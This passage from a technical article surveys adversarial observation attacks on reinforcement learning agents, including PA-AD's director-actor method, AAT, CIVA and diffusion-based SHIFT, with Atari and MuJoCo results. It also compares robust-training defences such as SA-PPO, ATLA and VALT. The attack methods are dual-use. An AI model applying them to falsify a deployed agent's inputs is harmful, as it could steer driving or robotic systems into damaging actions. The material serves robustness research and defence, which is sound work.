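Unlike the end-to-end attack, PA-AD differentiates the victim's network at every step, during training and when the attack is in use. The attacker therefore needs the network's parameters and enough computing power to run the network forwards and backwards before the victim acts.

This adds almost no work for developers testing their own agent, since they already have the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that PA-AD is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

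An outsider could run the actor on a substitute agent instead. Sun and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The proof of optimality no longer applies, because an image that pushes the substitute in one direction may push the victim in another. The director could learn to correct for some of these errors if it trained on the real victim's rewards, but that would require many episodes with the victim.

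Only the actor needs the gradients, so other researchers have split the attack in the same way without white-box access. *Less is More* (2024) attacks driving agents using only their observations and actions. Its learned policy decides at each step whether to attack and, if so, chooses a "lure action". A separate stage then generates the perturbation. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) applies the idea to teams of agents. Its learned policy chooses which agent to deceive and which harmful action to induce, and a second step searches for a false observation that makes the agent take that action.

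## What did the director and actor attack achieve, and are there other ways to scale?

The main tests of PA-AD use image inputs, where its director chooses far fewer numbers than an end-to-end attacker does. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun and colleagues attacked undefended agents on eight Atari games. They trained seven victims with DQN and six with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method similar to PPO but without the clipping. The A2C victims sample their actions from the policy.

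Both learned attackers used the same training algorithm and learning rates. Each trained for 5 million frames against the DQN victims, which had trained for 6 million, and for 10 million frames against the A2C victims, which had also trained for 10 million.

### Scores on Atari games

The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes. The "best heuristic" is whichever of MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MinQ and MAD lowered the score most. MinQ works only on the DQN victims because it needs a Q network. The budget is in grey levels, which are brightness steps of 1/255 (about 0.0039).

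| Victim | Game | Budget, grey levels | No attack | Best heuristic | End-to-end | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Pong | 0.05 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 5765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN | Boxing | 0.26 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN | Alien | 0.19 | 1623 | 775 | 1693 | 256 |
| DQN | Tutankham | 0.19 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| DQN | Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
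| DQN | Seaquest | 0.13 | 10,650 | 2337 | 8152 | 2304 |
| A2C | Breakout | 0.13 | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C | Pong | 0.13 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C | RoadRunner | 0.51 | 34,367 | 5410 | 36,550 | 2773 |
| A2C | Alien | 0.26 | 1615 | 940 | 1661 | 507 |
| A2C | Tutankham | 0.26 | 258 | 134 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C | Seaquest | 1.28 | 1752 | 46 | 1752 | 4 |

PA-AD gave the lowest average in all 13 tests. The DQN victims for Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham got the lowest possible score, so these are rare cases where we know that an attack on a neural network has reached the worst case.

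PA-AD's lead over the heuristics is much smaller in some other games. In Seaquest, the DQN victim's two scores are effectively tied, since they differ by 33 points and the standard error is about 38. The 3-point lead in Freeway is also small, but scores there hardly vary between episodes, so that variation can't explain it.

The victim's average score of 5,765 in RoadRunner under MinQ is misleading, because the standard deviation is 12,331, more than twice the mean. The spread would be about that large if the victim scored zero in about four-fifths of the episodes and around 32,000 in the rest. Under PA-AD, it scored zero in every episode.

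A tester who relied on one heuristic would also have missed some weaknesses. MinBest with momentum was the best heuristic, or tied for best, in 11 of the 13 tests, but in RoadRunner it left the DQN victim with 15,823 points, nearly three times as many as MinQ did. MinQ, however, did little harm in Boxing, where the victim still scored 88.

PA-AD's lead probably comes from its director, which had millions of frames to learn which actions to aim for. A more thorough search of the image does not explain the lead, because the actor took one gradient step for each observation, while MinQ, MAD and MinBest with momentum took ten.

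### Changes smaller than one grey level

Twelve of the 13 budgets are smaller than one grey level. The budget for the DQN victim in Pong, 0.0002 on the scale from 0 to 1, is about a twentieth of a level. Rounding the perturbed image to the nearest level would remove any change smaller than half a level. Only the A2C attacks on Seaquest and RoadRunner could make changes large enough to remain, and in RoadRunner a change that used the full budget would round up to a whole level, almost twice the permitted size.

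The attacker must therefore alter the numbers after the agent's software has converted the pixels, rather than the screen or the camera image, as with Huang and colleagues' budget of 0.001. The attacker also makes new changes to the whole stack of four frames at every step, so the victim may see four different versions of the same frame as that frame moves through the stack. An intruder with this much access to the software could perhaps replace the agent's actions directly. These scores are better evidence of how sensitive the victims' networks are than of what someone could do by altering a picture.

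Tiny budgets make strong attacks easier to compare, because an ordinary gradient attack with a budget of one full level can already make a DQN agent lose Pong by the maximum margin.

PA-AD also outperforms the other attacks at budgets large enough that rounding doesn't erase the perturbations. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended A2C agent that scored 1228 in Bank Heist without an attack, and averaged the results over 50 episodes.

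| Budget | Random noise | End-to-end | MAD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 1223 | 1132 | 1095 | 972 | 436 |
| 3 grey levels | 1064 | 928 | 913 | 697 | 284 |

A single FGSM step with a budget of one level moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly one level, so an 8-bit file can store the result. Sun and colleagues also varied the budget for three DQN and three A2C victims, and PA-AD did the most damage throughout.

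### Could the end-to-end attack catch up?

The end-to-end attacker may fail on Atari games because of how it explores. It starts with random perturbations and can learn only from those that change what the victim does. An Atari input has 28,224 numbers. If the victim's network is roughly linear within the perturbation budget and every number matters equally, changes that all push the output in the same direction have an effect proportional to 28,224. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their typical effect is proportional to the square root of 28,224, which is 168, making them 168 times weaker. The ratio is only about 10.5 for Ant's 111 input numbers and 3.3 for Hopper's 11.

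With a budget of a fraction of a grey level, random exploration may almost never change the victim's action, so the attacker's rewards would carry almost no information about its perturbations. A larger budget should help, and the Bank Heist scores fit this explanation. The end-to-end attack did clearly more damage than random noise at both budgets, so it had learned something, but MinBest did more damage without any training.

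The choice of training settings may also matter. On the Walker2d robot, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of two learning rates, PPO's clipping threshold and the strength of a bonus for random exploration. Only one combination produced an end-to-end attacker that reduced the victim's score to between 1000 and 2000. Most left it between 4000 and 4500, although random noise reduces it to about 3000. With PA-AD, about 10% of the combinations reduced the score to between 500 and 1000, and another 10% to between 1000 and 2000.

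At those rates, a tester who tried ten combinations at random would find an attack that brings the score below 2000 about 89% of the time with PA-AD and about 5% with the end-to-end method. The Atari comparison used one learning rate for each type of victim, so it may have missed a setting that suits the end-to-end attacker better. Because both attacks trained for the same number of steps, the comparison shows that the end-to-end attack learns much more slowly on images, but not that it would fail with longer training or better settings.

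### Results on robots

Sun and colleagues also attacked the four MuJoCo victims from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, with the same budgets. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | End-to-end | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 ± 542 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| Walker2d | 4472 ± 635 | 1086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
| Ant | 5687 ± 758 | −872 ± 436 | −2580 ± 872 |
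| HalfCheetah | 7117 ± 98 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |

PA-AD did more damage than the end-to-end attack on three of the four robots. Its scores are the lowest from 50 trained attackers. The end-to-end scores match those that Zhang and colleagues published after selecting from a larger number of attackers, so PA-AD's lead isn't explained by choosing from more attackers.

The largest gap is on Ant, where the end-to-end attacker chooses 111 numbers at each step and PA-AD's director chooses only 8. This fits the argument for a smaller search. But Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17-number observations and 6 motors, and a different attack does better on each, so the size of the search can't be the only factor.

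The HalfCheetah results also show that PA-AD, as implemented, can fall well short of an optimal attack. An optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as the end-to-end attacker, but PA-AD left the victim with 304 more points, a difference of nearly six standard errors. The actor's approximate search could be responsible, or the director may have converged to a poor strategy.

PA-AD also took less time to train, even though its actor computes a gradient at every step. For the same number of steps, training took 1.46 hours instead of 1.92 on Walker2d, 1.40 instead of 1.76 on HalfCheetah, and 3.76 instead of 4.88 on Ant. These savings of 20% to 24% are modest compared with the difference in how often each method finds a strong attack.

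Small tasks show more directly how close an attack comes to the worst case. In MountainCar, the lowest possible score is −200, which the agent gets if the car doesn't leave the valley in time. Against a DQN victim, PA-AD lowered the score to −199.45, while the end-to-end attack, with the same number of training steps, lowered it only to −128.

Observations in MountainCar have only two numbers, so the end-to-end attack's poor result can't be due to a huge search space. Sun and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards, which tell the attacker little about which perturbations help. PA-AD has less to explore because its actor always pushes the victim as far as it can towards the chosen action. End-to-end training can do better than −128 on this task, though. Russo and Proutiere's learned attackers brought a different victim down to between −163 and −174.

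### Other attacks trained for long-term return

Russo and Proutiere's Pong attacker had already shrunk the search in another way, by shifting four hand-picked numbers instead of choosing every pixel. It planned for long-term return and needed no gradients from the victim. However, listing what matters would be much harder for the view from a car's camera. The attacker can also make only the changes its designer thought of, so even a perfectly trained one might miss the worst image within the budget.

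A generative network can replace the hand-made features. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks, including AdvRL-GAN, which perturbs a hidden representation instead of choosing each pixel separately. A policy gradient algorithm trains its image generator, so the attack also targets long-term return.

Their own attack, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), learns from a fixed set of recorded attacks. These can be as simple as random noise or FGSM. For each recorded perturbation $\delta$, AAT estimates how much more the attacker gains from it than it would normally gain in that situation. This is the perturbation's advantage, $A$, and it includes the effect on later rewards. Because estimates for rarely seen situations can be far too high, AAT compresses them:

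$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while an estimate of 9 becomes 0.9. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to produce perturbations from the compressed advantage and the recent states, actions and perturbations. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. This takes one forward pass, with no gradient search.

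In Breakout, four victims trained with different algorithms scored 356 to 427 without an attack and 6 to 8 under AAT. They scored 46 to 66 under PA-AD, which was weaker than one-step FGSM (34 to 41). This contradicts *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, where PA-AD beat every heuristic attack on this game.

The two experiments used different victims and different limits on the perturbation. The experiment by He and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. They say PA-AD is weak because it ignores earlier perturbations. But in theory memory gives an attacker no advantage against a memoryless victim, so poor training or a weak search by the actor is a more likely explanation.

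He and colleagues also tested PA-AD without access to the victim's network, which Sun and colleagues had suggested but not tried. They computed the perturbations on a substitute agent and applied them to the real victim's observations. The DQN victim still scored 98 points, compared with 46 when PA-AD used the victim's own network. AdvRL-GAN lost much less of its strength and left the victim with 41 points, while AAT left it with 28.

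### Image attacks that do not plan

Many recent attacks on image inputs improve the perturbation without learning from its later consequences. Schott and colleagues class attacks that optimize an immediate change in the victim's output as short-term. One of these is the distribution-aware projected gradient descent attack (DAPGD), which Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, propose as an improvement on attacks that target a single sampled action. It compares the victim's whole action distribution before and after the perturbation, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

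$$D_B = -\ln \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a|s)\,\pi(a|\hat{s})}$$

DAPGD has the same weakness as MAD. If a victim picks the better of two actions with probability 0.6 and the attacker can shift this by 0.3 either way, raising it to 0.9 gives a distance of 0.067 and lowering it to 0.3 gives 0.048. The attack would choose the larger distance, which helps the victim.

*CIVA* addresses image size more directly. Its victims are DreamerV3 agents, which build an internal memory from a sequence of 64-by-64 colour images, each with 12,288 numbers. The attacker first runs an ordinary gradient attack on frames from an undisturbed episode and collects the perturbations. The attacker then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to extract the 32 patterns that best reproduce them. During the real attack, the attacker searches only over the weights of these patterns, and averages them with the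 previous frame's weights so that the perturbation changes smoothly.

On a simulated walking task with a budget of 24 grey levels, CIVA reduced the score from 952 to about 704, while MAD reduced it only to 935. Another attack, which added the same perturbation to every frame, reduced it to 731, so most of the damage didn't require adapting the perturbation to the current frame.

CIVA minimizes the victim's own estimate of its future return but, as with the earlier attack that minimized $V(\hat{s})$, an image that lowers this estimate need not trigger a bad action. Reinforcement learning could choose the 32 weights instead, which would give an end-to-end attack with about as many outputs as PA-AD's director has on an Atari game.

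Image generators can also produce false observations that look natural but differ from the truth in important ways, such as a street scene without its pedestrians. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind called SHIFT. A different group developed PA-AD. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model learns from undisturbed episodes to generate a plausible next frame from the last few frames and actions. At each denoising step, SHIFT nudges the image towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low $Q^\pi(s,a)$. A separate network keeps the result realistic.

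SHIFT has no limit on the change to each pixel, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the Atari table. When it attacked every frame, it reduced an undefended DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 1 in Freeway. In a driving simulator, the score fell from 40 to 10.

SHIFT nudges frames towards a low Q value, which is the MinQ objective, so it doesn't plan for later attacks either. The Freeway scores of a second version, which builds an imaginary but consistent sequence of frames, suggest that this lack of planning matters. The victim kept 12.2 points when this version nudged every frame, but only 6.2 when it nudged at most a quarter of them, choosing those where the victim's best and worst actions differed most in Q value. With ten runs each, the difference is about three standard errors. An attacker who planned ahead would never do worse by being allowed to nudge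 every frame, because it could skip any frame where nudging didn't help.

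## Can an agent be made robust by training against a learned adversary?

The obvious defence is to train the agent while a learned attacker falsifies its observations. This helps, but the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. The most robust agents in the original experiments also have a memory and are penalised during training for abrupt responses.

### Why no single policy is best everywhere

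A frozen victim has one worst attack, which is the worst from every starting state. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that a memoryless victim need not have one best defence. Their counterexample is the three-state task in which acting at random beats the policy that is best without an attack. The states form a circle, and the agent can stay put or move on to the next one. Moving on from state 1 pays 1, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. Everything else pays 0. The discount is 0.99, and the attacker may report any of the three states at any time. (The printed list of transitions contains errors; this version matches the values in the paper.)

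Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two, and its value is 100 from every state. The table gives the values of several policies under the strongest attack. The last row is an extra calculation for comparison.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
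| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first policy fails because the attacker can report state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in any other state. Each report triggers the wrong action. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and all six fail this way. The other two always take the same action, so false reports cannot affect them.

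If every episode starts in state 1, choosing at random beats all eight deterministic policies. From states 2 and 3, however, always staying has twice the value of choosing at random. In an ordinary MDP, a random policy is never necessary, because some deterministic policy is at least as good in every state.

No other memoryless policy is best from every starting state either. To earn the full 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. If it might ever move on when it reads "state 1", the attacker would report state 1 in states 2 and 3. So it must stay whatever it reads, and then it earns nothing from state 1, where a random policy earns 50.

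In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action for each state separately. Under attack, the same observation may come from several true states, so an action that helps in one can hurt in another. The developer therefore has to decide which starting states matter. With PPO, this decision is implicit, because the algorithm maximizes the average return over the states in which training episodes begin.

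### What memory can add

Suppose every episode in the three-state task starts in state 1. An agent that remembers whether it has already moved can move on once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the attacker reports. A memoryless policy cannot guarantee more than about 61, because an attacker who always reports the same state forces it to move on with the same probability at every step. The best choice for that probability is close to 0.1.

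Memory also helps when the observations still carry some information. Against a fixed attacker, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each observation gives only partial information about the true state. Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast this with training against an opponent who acts in the environment. If that opponent is fixed, the agent still sees the true state and has an ordinary MDP to solve.

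For example, Zhang and colleagues obtained the gridworld agent that collected nearly the full reward under attack by giving the POMDP to a standard solver. The solver returned a controller with a small memory of eight internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and each new observation switches the controller to another state. However, the solver was given an exact model of that attacker's behavior, and a new attacker trained against the controller might find another weakness.

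Such solvers cannot handle a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore used PPO with an LSTM, which summarizes the history $h_t = (\hat{s}_0, a_0, \hat{s}_1, a_1, \dots, \hat{s}_t)$. The PPO objective stays the same, except that the policy and the value network depend on $h_t$ instead of the latest observation alone. Training backpropagates errors through up to 100 steps, so the agent can learn to check an observation against its earlier observations and actions.

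### Penalizing abrupt responses

A different defence is based on the theorem that bounds an attacker's damage in terms of the largest change it can cause in the victim's action probabilities. SA-PPO, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, adds a penalty for such changes to PPO's objective.

A robot's PPO policy usually draws its motor commands from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. For such a policy, the penalty is

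$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the states in the training batch and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a robot has one motor, the standard deviation of its command is 0.5, and the worst reading shifts the mean command by 0.2. That state adds $\kappa \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4^2 = 0.08\kappa$ to the penalty.

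The maximum inside the sum is hard to find, and Zhang and colleagues tried two methods. One is a gradient search with added random noise, which may miss the worst reading. The other is a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds to compute an upper limit on how far the command can move. Training then lowers this limit, which the true maximum can't exceed.

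The theorem gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but it guarantees almost nothing for the trained agents. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. No victim can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if no permitted reading changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.01 in total variation. Under SA-PPO's formula, this limits the shift in the one-motor robot's mean command to about 2% of the command's standard deviation, or 0.01. The limit must also hold in every state, whereas the penalty covers only the states the agent visits in training.

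Smoothness also does not guarantee a high return, because the bound only compares a policy's return under attack with its return without one. In the three-state task, a policy that always stays incurs no penalty and loses no return to the attacker, but it earns nothing from state 1.

In practice, SA-PPO worked far better than the bound would suggest. In the 2020 tests, the strongest attack, a gradient attack, reduced the score of a plain PPO agent for Humanoid, a robot with 376 numbers in its observation, from 5271 to 884. The SA-PPO agent trained with the gradient search still scored 6074 under attack. It scored 6624 without an attack, so the penalty also improved ordinary performance.

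The same paper's version for DQN agents penalizes the network unless the preferred action keeps a small lead in Q value for every permitted image. Against a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of one grey level, agents trained with the relaxation kept their full scores of 21 in Pong and 30 in Freeway. Undefended agents scored −21 and 0.

Simply training on attacked observations did much worse. Agents that saw gradient attacks on half of their training frames still scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway under attack. On the robots, the same approach with PPO largely prevented learning. The Walker2d agent scored −11 without an attack, compared with 4620 for plain PPO.

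### Training the victim and the attacker in turn

Those agents trained against weak attacks. A year later, Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA, which replaces the gradient attack with the end-to-end learned attacker and updates that attacker throughout training.

1. Create a victim network and an attacker network, each with its own value network and random parameters.
2. Run the victim while the attacker, now frozen, falsifies its observations. Store the false observations, the actions and the rewards.
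3. Update the victim with PPO.
4. Freeze the victim and run the two together again. Store the true states, the perturbations and the negated rewards.
5. Update the attacker with PPO, then return to step 2.

The victim trains on the false observations because they are all it will have once deployed. Zhang and colleagues tried using the true states for its policy and advantage estimates, and the resulting agents did worse.

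In these experiments, the attacker and the victim each get one update per round, so the attacker is never fully trained against the current victim. Training it to convergence after every victim update would follow the theory more closely but take far more steps.

For each type of training, Zhang and colleagues again took the median agent of 21 and attacked it in six ways. The final test included newly trained end-to-end attackers but not the attacker from training. Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest average score under any of the six attacks.

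| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| PPO with gradient attacks | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| PPO with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
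| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

The full combination, in the last row, has the highest score under attack on every robot, although on Walker2d it leads ATLA with memory alone by only 20 points. On Ant, it keeps 70% of its unattacked score, while plain PPO walks backwards.

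### How much does the learned attacker contribute?

Training against the learned attacker raised the worst score of a memoryless agent on all four robots, by between 340 and 2830 points. On every robot, it also did better than training with gradient attacks. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained with gradient attacks had a lower worst score than plain PPO, presumably because they had adapted to one kind of attack and remained vulnerable to others.

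However, the memoryless ATLA agent has a lower worst score than SA-PPO on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues write that it beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their table it scores 976 against SA-PPO's 1076 on Hopper and 2213 against 2908 on Walker2d. The Hopper gap is within the noise. The gap on Ant is by far the largest, at 33 against 2511. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, so the end-to-end attacker has the most to learn there, and a poorly trained attacker may miss many weaknesses.

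Memory has little effect by itself. It changes plain PPO's worst score by less than 400 points on every robot, and lowers it on HalfCheetah. If the agent's readings are always accurate in training, it isn't rewarded for learning to check them. Memory is more useful in ATLA, where it raises the worst score by 248 to 1006 points.

The smoothness penalty then adds 3049 points on Ant and 2321 on HalfCheetah. This fits the distinction between the two sources of weakness, since the penalty makes the network less sensitive while the attacker and the memory address weaknesses in the policy. But the table doesn't include an agent trained with memory and the penalty but without an attacker, so we can't tell how much of the best agent's robustness comes from the attacker.

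Another experiment suggests that the penalty isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO agents for Hopper with increasing values of $\kappa$, and none matched their ATLA agents under the strongest attack. At $\kappa = 1$, the agent scored only 1436 without an attack. When $\kappa$ is too large, the robot responds too similarly to neighbouring readings to make the corrections it needs to keep hopping.

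The loss in performance without attacks depends on the robot and the defence. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO loses almost half of the plain agent's score, while the full combination loses 13%. On Ant, the losses are 25% and 6%. An agent with a high worst score under attack may therefore be a poor choice if attacks are rare.

ATLA also needs more training. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 5 million steps on three of the robots, compared with 2 million for plain PPO. On Ant, they used 10 million steps for both methods. They report that training always converged, but robustness did not rise steadily. Under the RS attack, the full combination on Hopper scored 3181 after 80% of training and 2244 at the end.

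These worst scores are only upper limits on what the agents would score under an optimal attack. For four of the 12 agents trained with some form of ATLA, RS did more damage than the best of the new learned attackers, so those attackers were not optimal. Sun and colleagues later lowered some of the scores further with PA-AD.

### A smaller search, or no attacker at all

If the end-to-end attacker is too weak on large observations, one remedy is to train against a stronger one. Sun and colleagues did this in PA-ATLA, which keeps the alternating procedure but uses the director and actor attack from PA-AD. Only the director learns during the attacker's turn. The actor computes each perturbation from the victim's current network, so it adapts immediately when the victim changes.

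Both methods still spend steps in the environment on the attacker. WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this by estimating the worst case from the victim's own experience. It trains a second Q function alongside the usual one. For a deterministic victim, the idea in outline is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{reach}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where $A_{\text{reach}}(s')$ contains the actions that false observations could trigger in the next state $s'$. This is the attacker's Bellman equation, written in terms of actions instead of observations. A convex relaxation gives a set that contains every reachable action, and a gradient search looks for the worst of them. The victim then trains on a mixture of the ordinary value and the worst-case value.

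Training against a learned adversary gives the agent a reason to choose a safer route as well as a smoother response. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two bridges over a valley, one short but narrow and the other longer but wide. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be safer in fog. Only limiting how much each action changes does not make the agent compare the two routes.

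### Virtual alternating training

PPO discards the steps it has recorded after each update. Off-policy algorithms keep old steps and reuse them many times, so they need to collect far fewer. Nakanishi and colleagues wanted to use one of these algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a Q function and also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Alternating training makes reuse difficult because the stored reward for an attack came from an earlier version of the victim, and the current victim might respond to the same false reading with a different action.

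Their method, virtual alternating training (VALT), removes the attacker's separate training. It relies on a symmetry between the two sides. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the victim's return from taking action $a$ in the true state $s$ if the attack continues afterwards. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for varied actions, showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ then leaves the victim with

$$V(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,Q(s,a)$$

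and the attacker's value for the same choice is $-V(s,\hat{s})$. One Q function therefore serves both sides. This also corrects the flaw in MinQ, which uses Q values that assume the attack will stop after the current step.

A second change is that the attacker is not always as harmful as possible. VALT penalizes it for departing from random noise within the budget. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the attacker shows each permitted reading with a probability proportional to

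$$\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/T\big)$$

where $T$ sets how strongly it favours harmful readings. If two readings would leave the victim with returns of 10 and 8, the attacker picks the more harmful one 88% of the time at $T = 1$ and 55% of the time at $T = 10$. A network learns to produce readings with these probabilities. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise with the worst reading that a gradient search can find. For both versions, Nakanishi and colleagues prove that repeated updates of the Q values for a fixed victim still converge to one answer.

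Each training update calculates the effect of these attacks without carrying them out. The victim gathers experience from a mixture of true and perturbed observations, and an equal split generally worked well. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when every observation was perturbed, because the agent became too pessimistic.

Nakanishi and colleagues compared the methods on the four robots, testing each agent against eight attacks, including end-to-end attackers and PA-AD. As before, each cell gives the score without an attack and then the lowest score under attack, here over 20 episodes. The ATLA and VALT agents were also trained with the smoothness penalty, except on Walker2d. PA-ATLA uses it on every robot, and WocaR-PPO uses its own penalty.

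| Method | Steps, millions (Ant in brackets) | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 (10) | 3018 / 871 | 3895 / 540 | 5917 / −128 | 5628 / −404 |
| SA-PPO | 5 (10) | 3617 / 1528 | 4323 / 281 | 5613 / 2839 | 5543 / 3196 |
| ATLA | 10 (20) | 3484 / 1806 | 3948 / 2359 | 5082 / 3504 | 5433 / 2408 |
| PA-ATLA | 10 (20) | 2522 / 1020 | 3370 / 1625 | 5137 / 3235 | 5350 / 2700 |
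| WocaR-PPO | 2 (10) | 3689 / 1575 | 4579 / 3791 | 4388 / 1566 | 5501 / −637 |
| SAC | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 10,985 / −51 | 6583 / −1953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6350 / 2026 | 6790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 3297 / 3212 | 5901 / 3442 | 6027 / 4647 | 6332 / 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 3228 / 2986 | 5604 / 4981 | 5881 / 3584 | 6719 / 2757 |

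VALT needs about a seventh to a twentieth of ATLA's steps, and at least one of its versions has a higher worst score than ATLA on every robot. Part of this advantage comes from SAC itself. On Hopper, an undefended SAC agent keeps 93% of its score under attack, so a defence can add little. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC is naturally more robust on some tasks because it rewards varied actions.

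VALT's clearest advantage over the smoothness penalty is on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS keeps 4,647 points and SAC with the penalty keeps 2,026. VALT-SOFT also does far better than penalized SAC on Ant. But the penalty alone has the highest worst score on Walker2d (with SAC) and on Ant (with PPO). It leads VALT-SOFT by 199 points on Walker2d and 439 on Ant, though both leads could be chance, since VALT-SOFT's scores vary by more than 1,200 points between episodes.

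The SAC and PPO agents also faced slightly different attacks. Every SAC agent has a Q function that a MinQ attack can use, and VALT trains this function to predict the return under attack, which makes it especially useful to an attacker. MinQ was the most damaging attack on both VALT agents for Ant. The PPO agents have no Q function, so they faced a weaker attack on their value network. The table may therefore understate VALT's advantage over the PPO methods.

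ATLA beats SA-PPO on three robots here, which is some evidence that training against an attacker helps beyond the penalty alone, although ATLA also had twice as many training steps. On Walker2d, the difference depends heavily on the choice of attackers. SA-PPO scored 281 against an attacker trained with SAC, but more than 3,900 against those trained with PPO. PA-ATLA improves on ATLA only on Ant, as expected if a smaller search matters most for large observations. WocaR-PPO needs the least training of the PPO defences and is the best of them on Walker2d, but it fails on Ant.

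Nakanishi and colleagues also built a direct SAC version of ATLA, using SAC for the victim and PPO for the attacker. On HalfCheetah, it needed 6 million steps, and its worst score was 1823, lower than SAC with the penalty alone. They think the progress of the two sides is hard to balance in alternating training, and that VALT's softer attacker makes learning more stable. After a small change in the victim, a hard attacker may switch abruptly to a different false observation, while a soft one shifts its probabilities gradually.

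Robust training still lowers the score on HalfCheetah when there is no attack. SAC scores 10,985, and both VALT versions score about 45% less. On the other three robots, the drop is under 5% or zero.

### Limiting the attack so that the agent can still learn

An attack that is too strong can also stop the agent from learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, gives the example of a narrow bridge. False readings may do no lasting harm in an open field, but on the bridge they can make it impossible to cross. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but otherwise the attack leaves it with nothing to learn from.

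The proposed solution is to limit the attack by its effect on the achievable return. Let $Q^*$ be the best achievable value without an attack, and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if an agent that adapts to it can still reach

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

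With values of 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

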